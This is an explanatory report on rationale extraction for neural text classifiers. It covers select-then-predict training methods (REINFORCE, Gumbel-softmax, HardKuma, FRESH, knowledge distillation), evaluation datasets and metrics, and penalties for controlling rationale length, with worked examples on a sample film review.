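# Rationale extraction for text classifiers and the information-bottleneck control of rationale length

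## What a rationale is and how a select-then-predict classifier works

Rationale extraction is a set of techniques that give a reason for a text classifier's output. A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a document, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most are now neural networks, and a person can learn very little from their internal arithmetic about why a document got its label. A rationale is a short extract from the document, with no new words added, that is meant to justify the label.

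This report mainly concerns a design with two neural networks. A selector chooses the rationale, and a predictor outputs the label from the rationale without access to the rest of the document. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two such networks together. They call the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder. Later researchers kept this design but renamed its parts. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use "encoder" for the selector instead. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, contrast joint methods, which train the explaining component along with the classifier, with post-hoc methods, which explain a classifier after it has been trained.

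### One review, from text to label

Take this short film review:

1. The film opens on a ferry crossing in heavy fog.
2. A retired customs officer is travelling home to his daughter.
3. On board he meets a man he once had arrested.
4. The script is dull and the two leads look bored.
5. Most of the second act takes place below the deck.
6. The director made two short documentaries before this first feature.
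7. The crew shot the harbour scenes in Gdansk over winter.
8. A storm arrives, and the old quarrel comes out again.
9. I checked my watch four times and regretted the ticket.
10. It runs for two hours and opens here on Friday.

Sentences 4 and 9 contain the verdict, and the other eight cover the plot, the production and practical details. Every sentence has ten words, which is unnatural but keeps the arithmetic simple.

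The review is x = (x₁, …, x₁₀), with one entry per sentence, and its label is y, here "negative". The mask m has a 1 for each selected sentence and a 0 for each of the others, so the right mask for this review is m = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The rationale is z = m ⊙ x, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so z keeps only the selected sentences. The selection rate is 2/10, or 0.2, and the eight unselected sentences are the complement. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses this notation. Lei and colleagues use z for the mask and select single words instead of whole sentences.

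In the model of Paranjape and colleagues, the selector computes a vector for each of the ten sentences in the context of the others. From each vector it computes the probability that the sentence belongs in the rationale. It might output 0.9 for sentence 4, 0.8 for sentence 9, 0.3 for sentence 10 and 0.05 for each of the rest. During training, the model draws each sentence's mask entry at random with its probability. When it labels new reviews, it takes the top-scoring sentences up to a fixed share of the text. With a share of 20%, it selects sentences 4 and 9. The predictor then computes the label from those two sentences, say "negative" with probability 0.95. The mask applies in every layer of the predictor, so no information from the other eight sentences can enter.

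Only the predictor works under this restriction. The selector has the whole review available when it chooses.

### Learning from labels alone

Nobody tells the model of Lei and colleagues that sentences 4 and 9 are the right ones. Their reason is practical: in most applications, they write, the training data contain documents and labels and nothing else. They therefore train on exactly the data that an ordinary classifier would use and treat the rationale as a hidden variable. The predictor's errors supply the guidance. If the selector passes on sentences 2 and 7, the predictor has a customs officer and a harbour to work with and can do little better than guess. If it passes on sentences 4 and 9, the error falls. A penalty on the amount of selected text keeps the selector from passing on everything. (Because a mask entry is either zero or one, ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust it by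 small steps, and the training needs a workaround.)

Nine years earlier, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had started with rationales marked by people, aiming to train a more accurate classifier from fewer documents. One of the three highlighted the persuasive passages in 1,800 film reviews, about 8.5 per review. For each passage, they made a copy of the review without it and trained a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, to be less confident about the copy than about the original. On the ferry review, the classifier would have to be less sure of "negative" once sentence 4 was deleted. For a positive review x and its reduced copy v, the added condition is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where w is the classifier's weights and μ sets the size of the required drop in confidence.

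With the largest training set, 1,600 reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of those reviews gave 91.7%. Of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed, three took roughly twice as long to label a review and mark its rationales as to label it alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. The finished classifier still uses the full text of a new review and produces no rationale for it.

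In one of their side experiments, support vector machines trained only on the highlighted passages did worse than machines trained on reviews with the highlights removed. Both were tested on complete reviews, so the machines trained on highlights had to classify full documents after training on fragments. The result may not apply to a select-then-predict model, because its predictor receives extracts both in training and in use.

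### What a good rationale has to do

Lei and colleagues require a rationale to be short, preferably in connected phrases, and sufficient, meaning that the predictor reaches nearly the same output from the rationale as from the full text. Without a limit on length, the whole review would qualify as a rationale, since it is always sufficient.

Yu, Chang and colleagues added the condition in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) that a rationale should be comprehensive, meaning that the complement no longer supports the prediction. Sentence 4 of the ferry review is short and probably sufficient, but it is not comprehensive, because the remaining nine sentences include the one about the watch and the ticket, which also supports the prediction. The condition also guards against a training failure in which the two networks learn to use meaningless words as signals for the label. However,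 it conflicts with brevity. Two sentences can hold all the evidence in this review, but no short extract can hold all the evidence in a review with a complaint in every paragraph.

These conditions concern the text and the label, not whether the rationale tells us anything true about the classifier. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that much of the literature had conflated. A rationale is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that reviews mentioning a two-hour running time are mostly negative, and it labels the ferry review "negative" because of sentence 10. An explanation that displays sentences 4 and 9 would be plausible but unfaithful. One that displays sentence 10 would be faithful, though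 most readers would take it for a mistake.

The false explanation does more harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning. Asking people which explanations look right does not test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A measured benefit to users does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations go with the correct answers, even though every highlight is random. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social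 Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

DeYoung and colleagues regard select-then-predict models as faithful by construction, since we know exactly which words the predictor used. Jacovi and Goldberg, discussing such claims in general, argue that built-in interpretability is only a claim until somebody has tested it. DeYoung and colleagues propose numerical scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but in their experiments they apply them only to models that rate the importance of every word.

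### The data

Most of the evidence comes from two collections. The older one is from BeerAdvocate, a website where users review beers and rate each one's appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall quality. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) introduced it to research, and one of the paper's tasks was to find the sentences that discuss each aspect. Lei and colleagues count 1.58 million reviews, averaging 145 words. Annotators have recorded which aspect each sentence covers in 994 of them, and these reviews serve as the test set. The task is to predict the rating of one aspect, rescaled to between 0 and 1, from the whole review.

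A beer that people like tends to score well on everything, and the average correlation between two ratings is 63.5%. A model could therefore predict the appearance rating quite well from a sentence about smell, so training would do little to make it select the sentence about appearance. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues selected, for each aspect, a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverge more.

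The annotations mark what a sentence is about, not whether it justifies the rating. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues consider the task relatively easy because a single sentence with a clear opinion often covers the whole aspect, and a selector can therefore succeed by recognising the topic.

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is the newer collection. DeYoung and colleagues assembled it from seven existing datasets, all with human-marked rationales. In the table, a token is a word or punctuation mark, and the share of marked text is measured on the training documents. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement between annotators and is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

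| Dataset | What the model decides | Tokens per document | Text marked as rationale | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome in a clinical trial | 4,761 | 1.34% | not measured |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.64% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 9.35% | 0.71 |
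| FEVER | Whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a commonsense question is right | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Paranjape and colleagues use the first five and BeerAdvocate. They leave out CoS-E and e-SNLI, whose inputs of one or two sentences are too short for sentence selection.

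The highlights in the film reviews come from Zaidan and colleagues, who asked annotators to mark enough passages to be convincing, but not necessarily all of them. DeYoung and colleagues later paid people to mark every relevant passage in a set of 50 reviews. These exhaustive highlights cover 19.1% of the text, while the original ones cover 7.45% of the text in the validation reviews. The original instructions affect every score computed on the reviews, because a model can lose points for selecting a good sentence that the first annotator left unmarked after marking enough others.

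### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose people marked sentences 4 and 9 of the ferry review, twenty words in all, and a word-level selector returned three fragments: "dull and the two leads look bored" (seven words), "regretted the ticket" (three words) and "It runs for two hours" (five words).

Precision is the share of selected words that people also marked, here 10 of 15, or 0.67. Recall is the share of marked words that the model selected, here 10 of 20, or 0.50. Token F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). It is high only when both are high, and here it is 0.57.

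Intersection-over-union F1 (IOU F1) compares whole fragments. The IOU of a selected fragment and a marked one is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that at least one of them contains. The first fragment shares seven words with sentence 4, and together they cover ten, so its IOU is 0.7. The second gets 0.3 and the third gets 0. A fragment counts as a match if its IOU exceeds a threshold. DeYoung and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5, at which only the first fragment matches, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and IOU F1 is 0.40. Paranjape and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, at which two fragments match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and IOU F1 is 0.80. Because the same selection scores twice as high at the lower threshold, IOU figures from the two papers can't be compared without checking the threshold.

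Lei and colleagues report precision but not recall on the beer reviews. When their model selected 14% of the words for appearance, 96.3% of those words were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a model that ranks words by attention weight and 38.3% for a support vector machine. Their model's precision for palate was 80.2%. These are strong results for a model trained without marked rationales, though a selector that picked only the word "colour" from every review could achieve similar precision on appearance.

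People do not agree perfectly on rationales either. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues, four annotators each averaged between 5 and 11 marked passages per review. One annotator's passages overlapped with only 42% of another's. In four cases, two annotators highlighted some of the same words but drew opposite conclusions, once from a sentence that began "Even with its numerous flaws".

### Entropy, mutual information and Kullback-Leibler divergence

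The mathematics of rationale length rests on these three quantities.

The entropy of a label Y with probabilities p(y), H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty about the label in bits. If half of all reviews are negative and half are positive, the entropy before reading a review is 1 bit. If the rationale makes one label 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the rationale. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses conditional entropy to state comprehensiveness exactly. The entropy of the label given the complement must exceed its entropy given the rationale by at least a constant h. If the complement leaves 1 bit and the rationale leaves 0.47 bits, the gap is 0.53 bits, and the condition holds for any h up to that size.

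Mutual information, I(Z, Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. Suppose there are only four reviews, all equally likely. Two are negative and contain the sentence "The script is dull." Two are positive and contain "The script is a delight." Each review describes a different plot. Identifying a review takes 2 bits. If the rationale is always the sentence about the script, it narrows four reviews to two, so it carries 1 bit about the review. It also determines the label, so it carries the full 1 bit of information about the label. The rationale therefore omits half the information about the text but keeps all the information about the label, which is the aim of the information bottleneck, the principle that Paranjape and colleagues apply to rationales.

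Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. In rationale extraction, p is the selector's probability of keeping a given sentence, and q is a fixed target such as 0.2. For sentence 4, with a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.8), or about 1.65 bits. For a plot sentence with a probability of 0.05 it is 0.14 bits, and for a sentence at exactly 0.2 it is zero. Swapping p and q for sentence 4 changes the result to 1.97 bits. Neural-network code normally uses natural logarithms, which multiply all these values by 0.693, so the 1.65 bits for sentence 4 become 1.15.

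## Training a selector whose choices are all or nothing

To train a neural network, gradient descent computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. This works for the predictor, because a slight change in a weight slightly changes the probability of "negative". It fails for the selector, because the selector's output has to become a zero or a one before it affects anything.

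The selector keeps sentence 9 of the ferry review with probability 0.8. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and sets m₉ = 1 if the number is below 0.8. If the number is 0.35, raising the probability to 0.81 or lowering it to 0.79 leaves m₉ at 1, so the predictor receives the same text and makes the same error. The gradient is therefore zero, and the selector doesn't change. The mask changes only if the probability falls to 0.35 or lower, and then the error jumps. Replacing the random draw with a fixed threshold causes the same problem.

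The average error over all possible masks does change smoothly with the selector's probabilities. For the ferry review, the chance of drawing exactly sentences 4 and 9 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95⁷, or about 0.35, and a small change in any of the ten probabilities changes it slightly. In principle, one could compute the predictor's error for every mask, weight each error by the mask's probability and differentiate the sum. But ten sentences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 masks, so this one review would take 1,024 runs of the predictor at every training step. A beer review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ masks, or about 4.5 × 10⁴³.

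### REINFORCE

Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks, using a version of REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let C(m) be the cost of a mask m, which is the predictor's squared error plus a penalty on long or scattered selections. The selector's weights θ affect the average cost only through the mask probabilities p(m|x), so the gradient is

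∂/∂θ Σ p(m|x) C(m) = Σ C(m) · ∂p(m|x)/∂θ.

This sum still runs over every mask. However, the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∂p/∂θ = p · ∂log p/∂θ. Substituting this gives

Σ p(m|x) · C(m) · ∂log p(m|x)/∂θ = E[C(m) · ∂log p(m|x)/∂θ],

where E stands for the average over masks drawn from the selector. Drawing a few masks and averaging C(m) · ∂log p(m|x)/∂θ over them therefore estimates the gradient. The cost enters only as a number, so nothing has to pass backwards through the mask. The predictor needs no such trick, since ordinary gradient descent works on it for any given mask.

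The estimate is right on average, but single draws can be far off. Consider sentence 9, and suppose the loss is 0.2 when the mask includes it and 1.0 when it does not. Let s be the selector's raw score, or logit, for the sentence. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns s into the probability p = 0.8. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to s is m − p. A draw that includes the sentence gives an estimate of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a draw that omits it gives 1.0 × (−0.8) = −0.8. The exact gradient is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.128. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average the score rises, as it should. But draws that include the sentence, about four in five, lower the score slightly, and only the draws that omit it raise the score. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.34, more than two and a half times the size of the gradient.

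The noise is worse for a whole review because the same loss multiplies every sentence's term. If a draw selects sentences 2, 4 and 9, a low loss counts in favour of all three, even though sentence 2, which mentions a customs officer, did not contribute to it. The method needs many draws to distinguish the useful sentences from those selected alongside them.

A common way to reduce the variance is to subtract a constant from the cost. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the average of m − p is zero. If the constant is the average cost, here 0.36, the two possible estimates become −0.032 and −0.512. Both now have the correct sign, and the standard deviation falls to 0.19. Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction as a possible way to make their training more stable.

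Their training still worked well on the beer reviews. The selections for smell were poor in the first passes through the data but became precise after a few more. With 7% of the words selected, precision was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, compared with 88.4% and 65.3% for the attention model at the same rate. Precision for appearance was 96.3%. This selector takes its earlier choices into account at each word, which lets it prefer whole phrases. A simpler selector that decides on each word separately scored 94.8% for appearance, 93.8% for smell and 79.3% for palate, so most of the advantage over attention does not depend on using earlier choices.

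Lei and colleagues also tested their method on a task unrelated to opinions, finding similar questions on AskUbuntu, a help forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top. Using the whole body of each question gave 53.0%, while extracts with about 12% of the words gave 54.6%. The question titles, which users had written as summaries, gave 60.0%.

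### Gumbel-softmax

Paranjape and colleagues found REINFORCE unstable, with results that varied widely, and used Gumbel-softmax instead. Bao, Chang and colleagues had already made the same substitution in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018), where they used the model of Lei and colleagues to produce rationales in bulk. They said they chose Gumbel-softmax because it converges quickly and stably.

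The method starts from another way of making a random choice. For each option j, it draws uⱼ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ), which is a draw from the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the option with the largest log πⱼ + gⱼ, where πⱼ is the option's probability. This procedure selects each option with its intended probability, as *Generalized Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator for Generic Discrete Random Variables* (2020) sets out. All the randomness is now in the numbers gⱼ, which do not depend on the selector's weights. The only obstacle left is choosing the largest value. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) instead divide the values by a temperature τ and apply a softmax, a function that turns them into positive shares that add up to one.

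A mask entry has just two options, selected with probability p and not selected with probability 1 − p, and the formula reduces to

m* = σ( (log(p/(1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀) / τ ),

with two independent Gumbel draws, g₁ and g₀. The difference between the two draws follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative probabilities are given by σ. The chance that m* exceeds one half is therefore σ(log(p/(1 − p))), which is exactly p, at any temperature.

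For sentence 9, log(0.8/0.2) is 1.39. If the two draws differ by −0.90, the total is 0.49. The mask entry is then 0.52 at a temperature of 5, 0.62 at 1, and 0.99 at 0.1. Lowering the temperature moves all the entries toward zero or one, and raising it moves them toward one half.

A low temperature brings the masks closer to the hard ones the model will need in use, but it makes the gradients erratic. The derivative of m* with respect to the selector's score is m*(1 − m*)/τ. At a temperature of 0.1, this is 2.5 when the total is zero, 0.08 when the total is 0.49, and almost zero when the total is 2, so a few draws with totals near zero dominate training. At a temperature of 1, the derivative is never above 0.25 and is still 0.10 at a total of 2. A common compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

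At any temperature above zero, the predictor trains on sentence vectors multiplied by fractions. If the mask entry for sentence 9 is 0.62, the predictor receives that sentence's vectors multiplied by 0.62, along with the plot sentences' vectors multiplied by much smaller fractions. It can still learn to use the plot sentences, because a network can amplify small numbers. In use, the model of Paranjape and colleagues passes on the top-scoring sentences at full strength and leaves out the rest. The predictor's inputs then only approximately match those it was trained on, and it loses any help it had from text that was meant to be hidden.

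The straight-through estimator is one way to reduce the mismatch. The model rounds each m* to zero or one before passing it to the predictor, so the predictor trains on hard masks. The model then computes the gradient as if it had not rounded the values. This makes the gradient biased, so even averaging it over unlimited draws would not give the true gradient.

The formula Paranjape and colleagues print differs from the standard one. It adds a single Gumbel draw, g, to log p, divides the sum by τ and applies the sigmoid. The result exceeds one half when g is greater than −log p, which happens with probability 1 − e⁻ᵖ instead of p. Sentence 4, with p = 0.9, would get an entry above one half in 59% of draws, and even a sentence with p = 1 would do so in only 63%. Unlikely sentences would hardly be affected, since 1 − e⁻ᵖ is 0.049 when p is 0.05. The printed formula may be shorthand for the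 version with two draws, in which case the experiments do not have this problem. Only the released code can show which version ran, so the formula alone is no reason to doubt the results. Once trained, the selector would choose sentences by the same rule either way, because the choice depends only on how it ranks them.

### HardKuma

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, looked for random numbers that are often exactly zero or exactly one but can still change gradually. Their solution, HardKuma, builds on the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Two positive parameters, a and b, determine its shape, and the selector outputs a pair of them for every word. Drawing a mask entry h takes three steps:

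1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which follows the Kumaraswamy distribution.
2. Stretch the result to a slightly wider interval: t = l + (r − l)k, where l is below 0 and r is above 1.
3. Clip whatever falls outside: h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The paper illustrates this with a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1. If u is 0.1, then k is 0.036 and t is −0.057, so clipping gives exactly 0. If u is 0.5, t is 0.575, and clipping leaves it unchanged. If u is 0.9, t is 1.076, and clipping gives exactly 1.

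A Kumaraswamy draw falls below k with probability F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ. Since h is zero whenever the draw falls below −l/(r − l), here 0.1/1.2 = 0.083, the chance of an exact zero is F(0.083) = 0.16. The same reasoning gives a 0.21 chance of an exact one, which leaves 0.64 for the fractions in between. To drop a word, the selector can raise b to 5, which increases the chance of an exact zero to 0.82. Because this chance is an exact, smooth function of a and b, gradient descent can directly adjust the expected number of selected words, which helps when the model has to meet a target length.

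For a fixed u, h changes smoothly with a and b as long as t is between 0 and 1. Outside that range, clipping fixes h at 0 or 1 and the gradient is zero, so the prediction error contributes gradient to the selector only through words with a fractional h. The gradient is undefined at t = 0 and t = 1, but the probability that t equals either value is zero. Unlike straight-through gradient estimates, these are unbiased, but they are unbiased for a model that allows fractional selections.

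The trained model can still assign fractional values to words. For each word, it chooses the most likely of three outcomes: exactly zero, exactly one, or something in between. If the in-between outcome is most likely, the model uses the mean of the underlying Kumaraswamy distribution. This happens when a = b = 0.5, and the predictor then receives the word at 0.53 of its full strength. Bastings and colleagues count any word with a value above zero as selected.

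On the beer reviews, the HardKuma model reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, at selection rates of 13%, 7% and 7%. The REINFORCE model, rebuilt with the same kind of recurrent network, scored 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% at the same rates. Precision on palate improved by more than nine points, while the other two aspects had little room for improvement. The smoother gradients may not account for all of the gain, because the HardKuma model adjusted its own length penalty to hit the target rate, while the rebuilt model used a fixed one. Automatic adjustment made the rebuilt model unstable and sometimes led it to select every word.

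HardKuma had a similar advantage on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews that people have rated from very negative to very positive. When it selected about 40% of the words, HardKuma classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for REINFORCE and 47.4% for a model that used every word. Annotators had rated most of the words it dropped as neutral.

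HardKuma can also make the attention inside a classifier sparse. In a model that compares two sentences word by word, Bastings and colleagues used it to cut the attention links to 8.5% of possible word pairs, and accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.5%.

### Training in separate stages

REINFORCE, Gumbel-softmax and HardKuma all train the selector and the predictor together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), which trains the two in sequence, so no gradient has to pass through the mask.

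One method first trains an ordinary classifier on complete documents, using a version of BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text. It then scores how important each word was to this classifier, using either attention weights or the gradient of the output with respect to the word. The rationale is either the k highest-scoring words or the run of k consecutive words with the highest total score. Finally, the method trains a new classifier, the predictor, on the rationales alone. In the 100-word ferry review with k = 20, choosing individual words could select from both sentence 4 and sentence 9, but choosing a consecutive run could not, because forty words lie between them.

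The new predictor receives only the extract, so the importance scores do not have to explain the first classifier faithfully. A researcher can therefore use any scoring method, including ones shown to be unreliable as explanations.

The table gives macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) for the rule that picks the highest-scoring words. The parentheses show the lowest and highest results over different random starting points, and the percentages are selection rates. The Treebank task here has only positive and negative labels, the AG News task is to identify the topic of a news item, and the clinical-trial documents are abstracts.

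| Method | Treebank, 20% | AG News, 20% | Evidence Inference, 10% | Movie Reviews, 30% | MultiRC, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | .90 (.89–.90) | .94 (.94–.94) | .73 (.73–.78) | .95 (.93–.97) | .68 (.68–.69) |
| REINFORCE | .74 (.47–.84) | .92 (.90–.92) | .47 (.38–.53) | .87 (.80–.91) | .64 (.61–.65) |
| HardKuma variant | .59 (.58–.61) | .72 (.19–.80) | .50 (.38–.60) | not reported | .44 (.30–.55) |
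| FRESH, attention | .81 (.80–.82) | .91 (.90–.91) | .66 (.64–.70) | .94 (.93–.95) | .63 (.62–.64) |
| FRESH, gradients | .68 (.67–.70) | .86 (.85–.86) | .62 (.61–.64) | .93 (.92–.94) | .66 (.65–.67) |

On the Treebank, REINFORCE scored from .47 to .84 depending on the random seed, while FRESH with attention stayed within a two-point range. FRESH also has no length and continuity penalties to tune, whereas Jain and colleagues had to search for good REINFORCE settings again whenever they changed the target length.

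FRESH's accuracy advantage depends on choosing the right importance score for each dataset. With gradients, it did worse than REINFORCE on the Treebank, and with attention, it did slightly worse on AG News and MultiRC. Jain and colleagues also report that both joint methods tended to select either the whole text or none of it. The researchers therefore cut or filled the selections to length k before testing. This made the lengths equal, but it could give a predictor more or less text than it had trained on, which may explain part of the accuracy gap.

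HardKuma's poor performance is surprising after its success on the beer reviews. Bastings and colleagues had used recurrent networks. Jain and colleagues, who rebuilt the method with BERT, suggest that setting word vectors to zero may disrupt models like BERT, particularly when the lower layers are frozen during training, as they were in their experiments.

People could also use the extracts. Jain and colleagues asked three annotators to label each of 100 film reviews from its rationale. The annotators were right 92% of the time with consecutive passages chosen by FRESH, 88% with REINFORCE and 99% with human highlights. They were also right 84% of the time with random passages of the same length, so almost any third of a film review was usually enough to identify the label. On MultiRC, where annotators had to judge an answer to a question, FRESH was only slightly better than random passages,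 at 69% compared with 65%.

Separate training also means that the predictor's mistakes never improve the selection. If the first classifier gives sentence 9 a low score because sentence 4 already provided enough evidence for the label, FRESH leaves sentence 9 out, and no later stage can restore it. The selection rate is the same for every document, whether the evidence fills one sentence or half the page. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot adjust an extract once it has been made and does not explain why these words were chosen or how the predictor uses them. The extract is also a rationale for the new predictor's decision, not for the first classifier's.

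### Learning from a teacher's rationales

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe joint training as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words are useful, and the predictor needs useful words to become competent. They expected small networks to suffer most. Their method, REKD (Rationale Extraction with Knowledge Distillation), uses knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher". In REKD both are select-then-predict models, and the student learns from the teacher's selections as well as its labels.

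The student selects with straight-through Gumbel-softmax and is trained on a weighted sum of two losses. The first, with a weight of 0.3, is its prediction error plus a penalty for missing the target length. The second, with a weight of 0.7, measures how far the student is from the teacher. It adds the KL divergence between each of the teacher's mask entries and the student's corresponding entry before rounding, plus the divergence between their label probabilities. If the teacher's entry for sentence 9 is 0.9 and the student's is 0.3, that sentence adds 0.79 to the second loss before weighting, using natural logarithms.

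The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1 during training for both the student and the teacher. If the teacher's score and noise for a word add up to 2, the word's mask entry is 0.60 at the start and almost 1 at the end. The student is therefore trained to match soft mask entries first and nearly binary ones later.

Dai and Goebel tested REKD on IMDb film reviews with BERT models of three sizes. They also tested it on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat them much like words. The selection rate was about 10% for text and 15% for images. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

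| Student and task | Student, full input | Student, trained alone | Student with REKD | Teacher-size model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Small, IMDb | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| BERT Mini, IMDb | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| ViT Small, CIFAR-10 | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| ViT Small, CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% | 83.0% |
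| ViT Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% | 83.0% |

The image results support the expectation about small networks. On CIFAR-10, restricting the input lowered accuracy by 2 points for the large model, 9 for the small one and 17 for the smallest, and REKD recovered most of the loss. On text, even the smallest BERT lost only 1.4 points, so there was much less to recover. In one IMDb example, the smallest model, trained alone, misclassified a review because it contained harsh remarks about a television version of the film. When trained with the teacher, it classified the review correctly.

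With REKD, both BERT students did better from a tenth of the review than ordinary classifiers of the same size did from all of it. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher passes on strong patterns that the small classifiers had not found. But the ordinary classifiers had no teacher, so the comparison does not separate the effect of using rationales from the effect of having a teacher.

Their further tests on CIFAR-10 measured the effects of parts of the method separately. The smallest student scored 93.0% and got nearly the full benefit when it copied only the teacher's rationales. It scored 65.0% when it copied only the teacher's label probabilities, well below the 79.7% it reached alone. A student that learned from an earlier copy of itself reached 82.0%, so firm targets help a little even when the teacher is no better. Dropping the student's own loss, which makes the method resemble FRESH,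 lowered the smallest student's score by 0.8 points and the next size's by 0.1, so the student's own search for better rationales adds very little once a good set is available.

Dai and Goebel measure only accuracy at a fixed selection rate. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they reject agreement with people as an objective standard. In their example, a model predicts cancer from the hospital's name on a radiology report, and the name is both a truthful rationale and a useful warning. However, accuracy doesn't show whether the two networks are using meaningless words as signals for the label. Dai and Goebel expect a teacher's rationales to limit this in the student, if someone has first validated the teacher.

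## Controlling length with penalties, targets and fixed budgets

Training a model only to reduce prediction error does not keep its rationales short. A good predictor can ignore useless text, so an extra sentence rarely hurts the prediction and sometimes helps a little. Even the running time in sentence 10 of the ferry review might help, if two-hour films tend to get bad reviews. Bastings and colleagues point out that a selector trained only for accuracy can therefore end up passing on the whole text, which turns the model into an ordinary classifier.

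Paranjape and colleagues made the target rationale length in one model a trainable parameter. The penalty applied only to text beyond the target, so training could remove the penalty by raising the target. The trained model selected 99% of the sentences in film reviews and 98% of those in FEVER documents.

Without a limit, rationale length can also depend on the random starting point. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) tested fusedmax, an attention method that sets some words' weights to exactly zero and tends to give neighbouring words equal weight. Over five runs on the beer reviews, the share of words it kept ranged from 3% to 98%.

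### A price per word

Lei and colleagues add a penalty to the predictor's error:

Ω(m) = λ₁‖m‖ + λ₂ Σ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

Here ‖m‖ is the number of selected words, and the sum counts the places where the mask changes from zero to one or back. The first term favours short rationales, and the second favours whole phrases over isolated words.

On the beer reviews, they tried values of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 for λ₁ and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, these are the penalties for five possible selections from the ferry review, which has 100 words:

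| Selection | Words | Changes in the mask | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 4 | 10 | 2 | 0.0042 |
| Ten isolated words from the middle of the review | 10 | 20 | 0.0150 |
| Sentences 4 and 5 | 20 | 2 | 0.0072 |
| Sentences 4 and 9 | 20 | 4 | 0.0084 |
| The whole review | 100 | 0 | 0.0300 |

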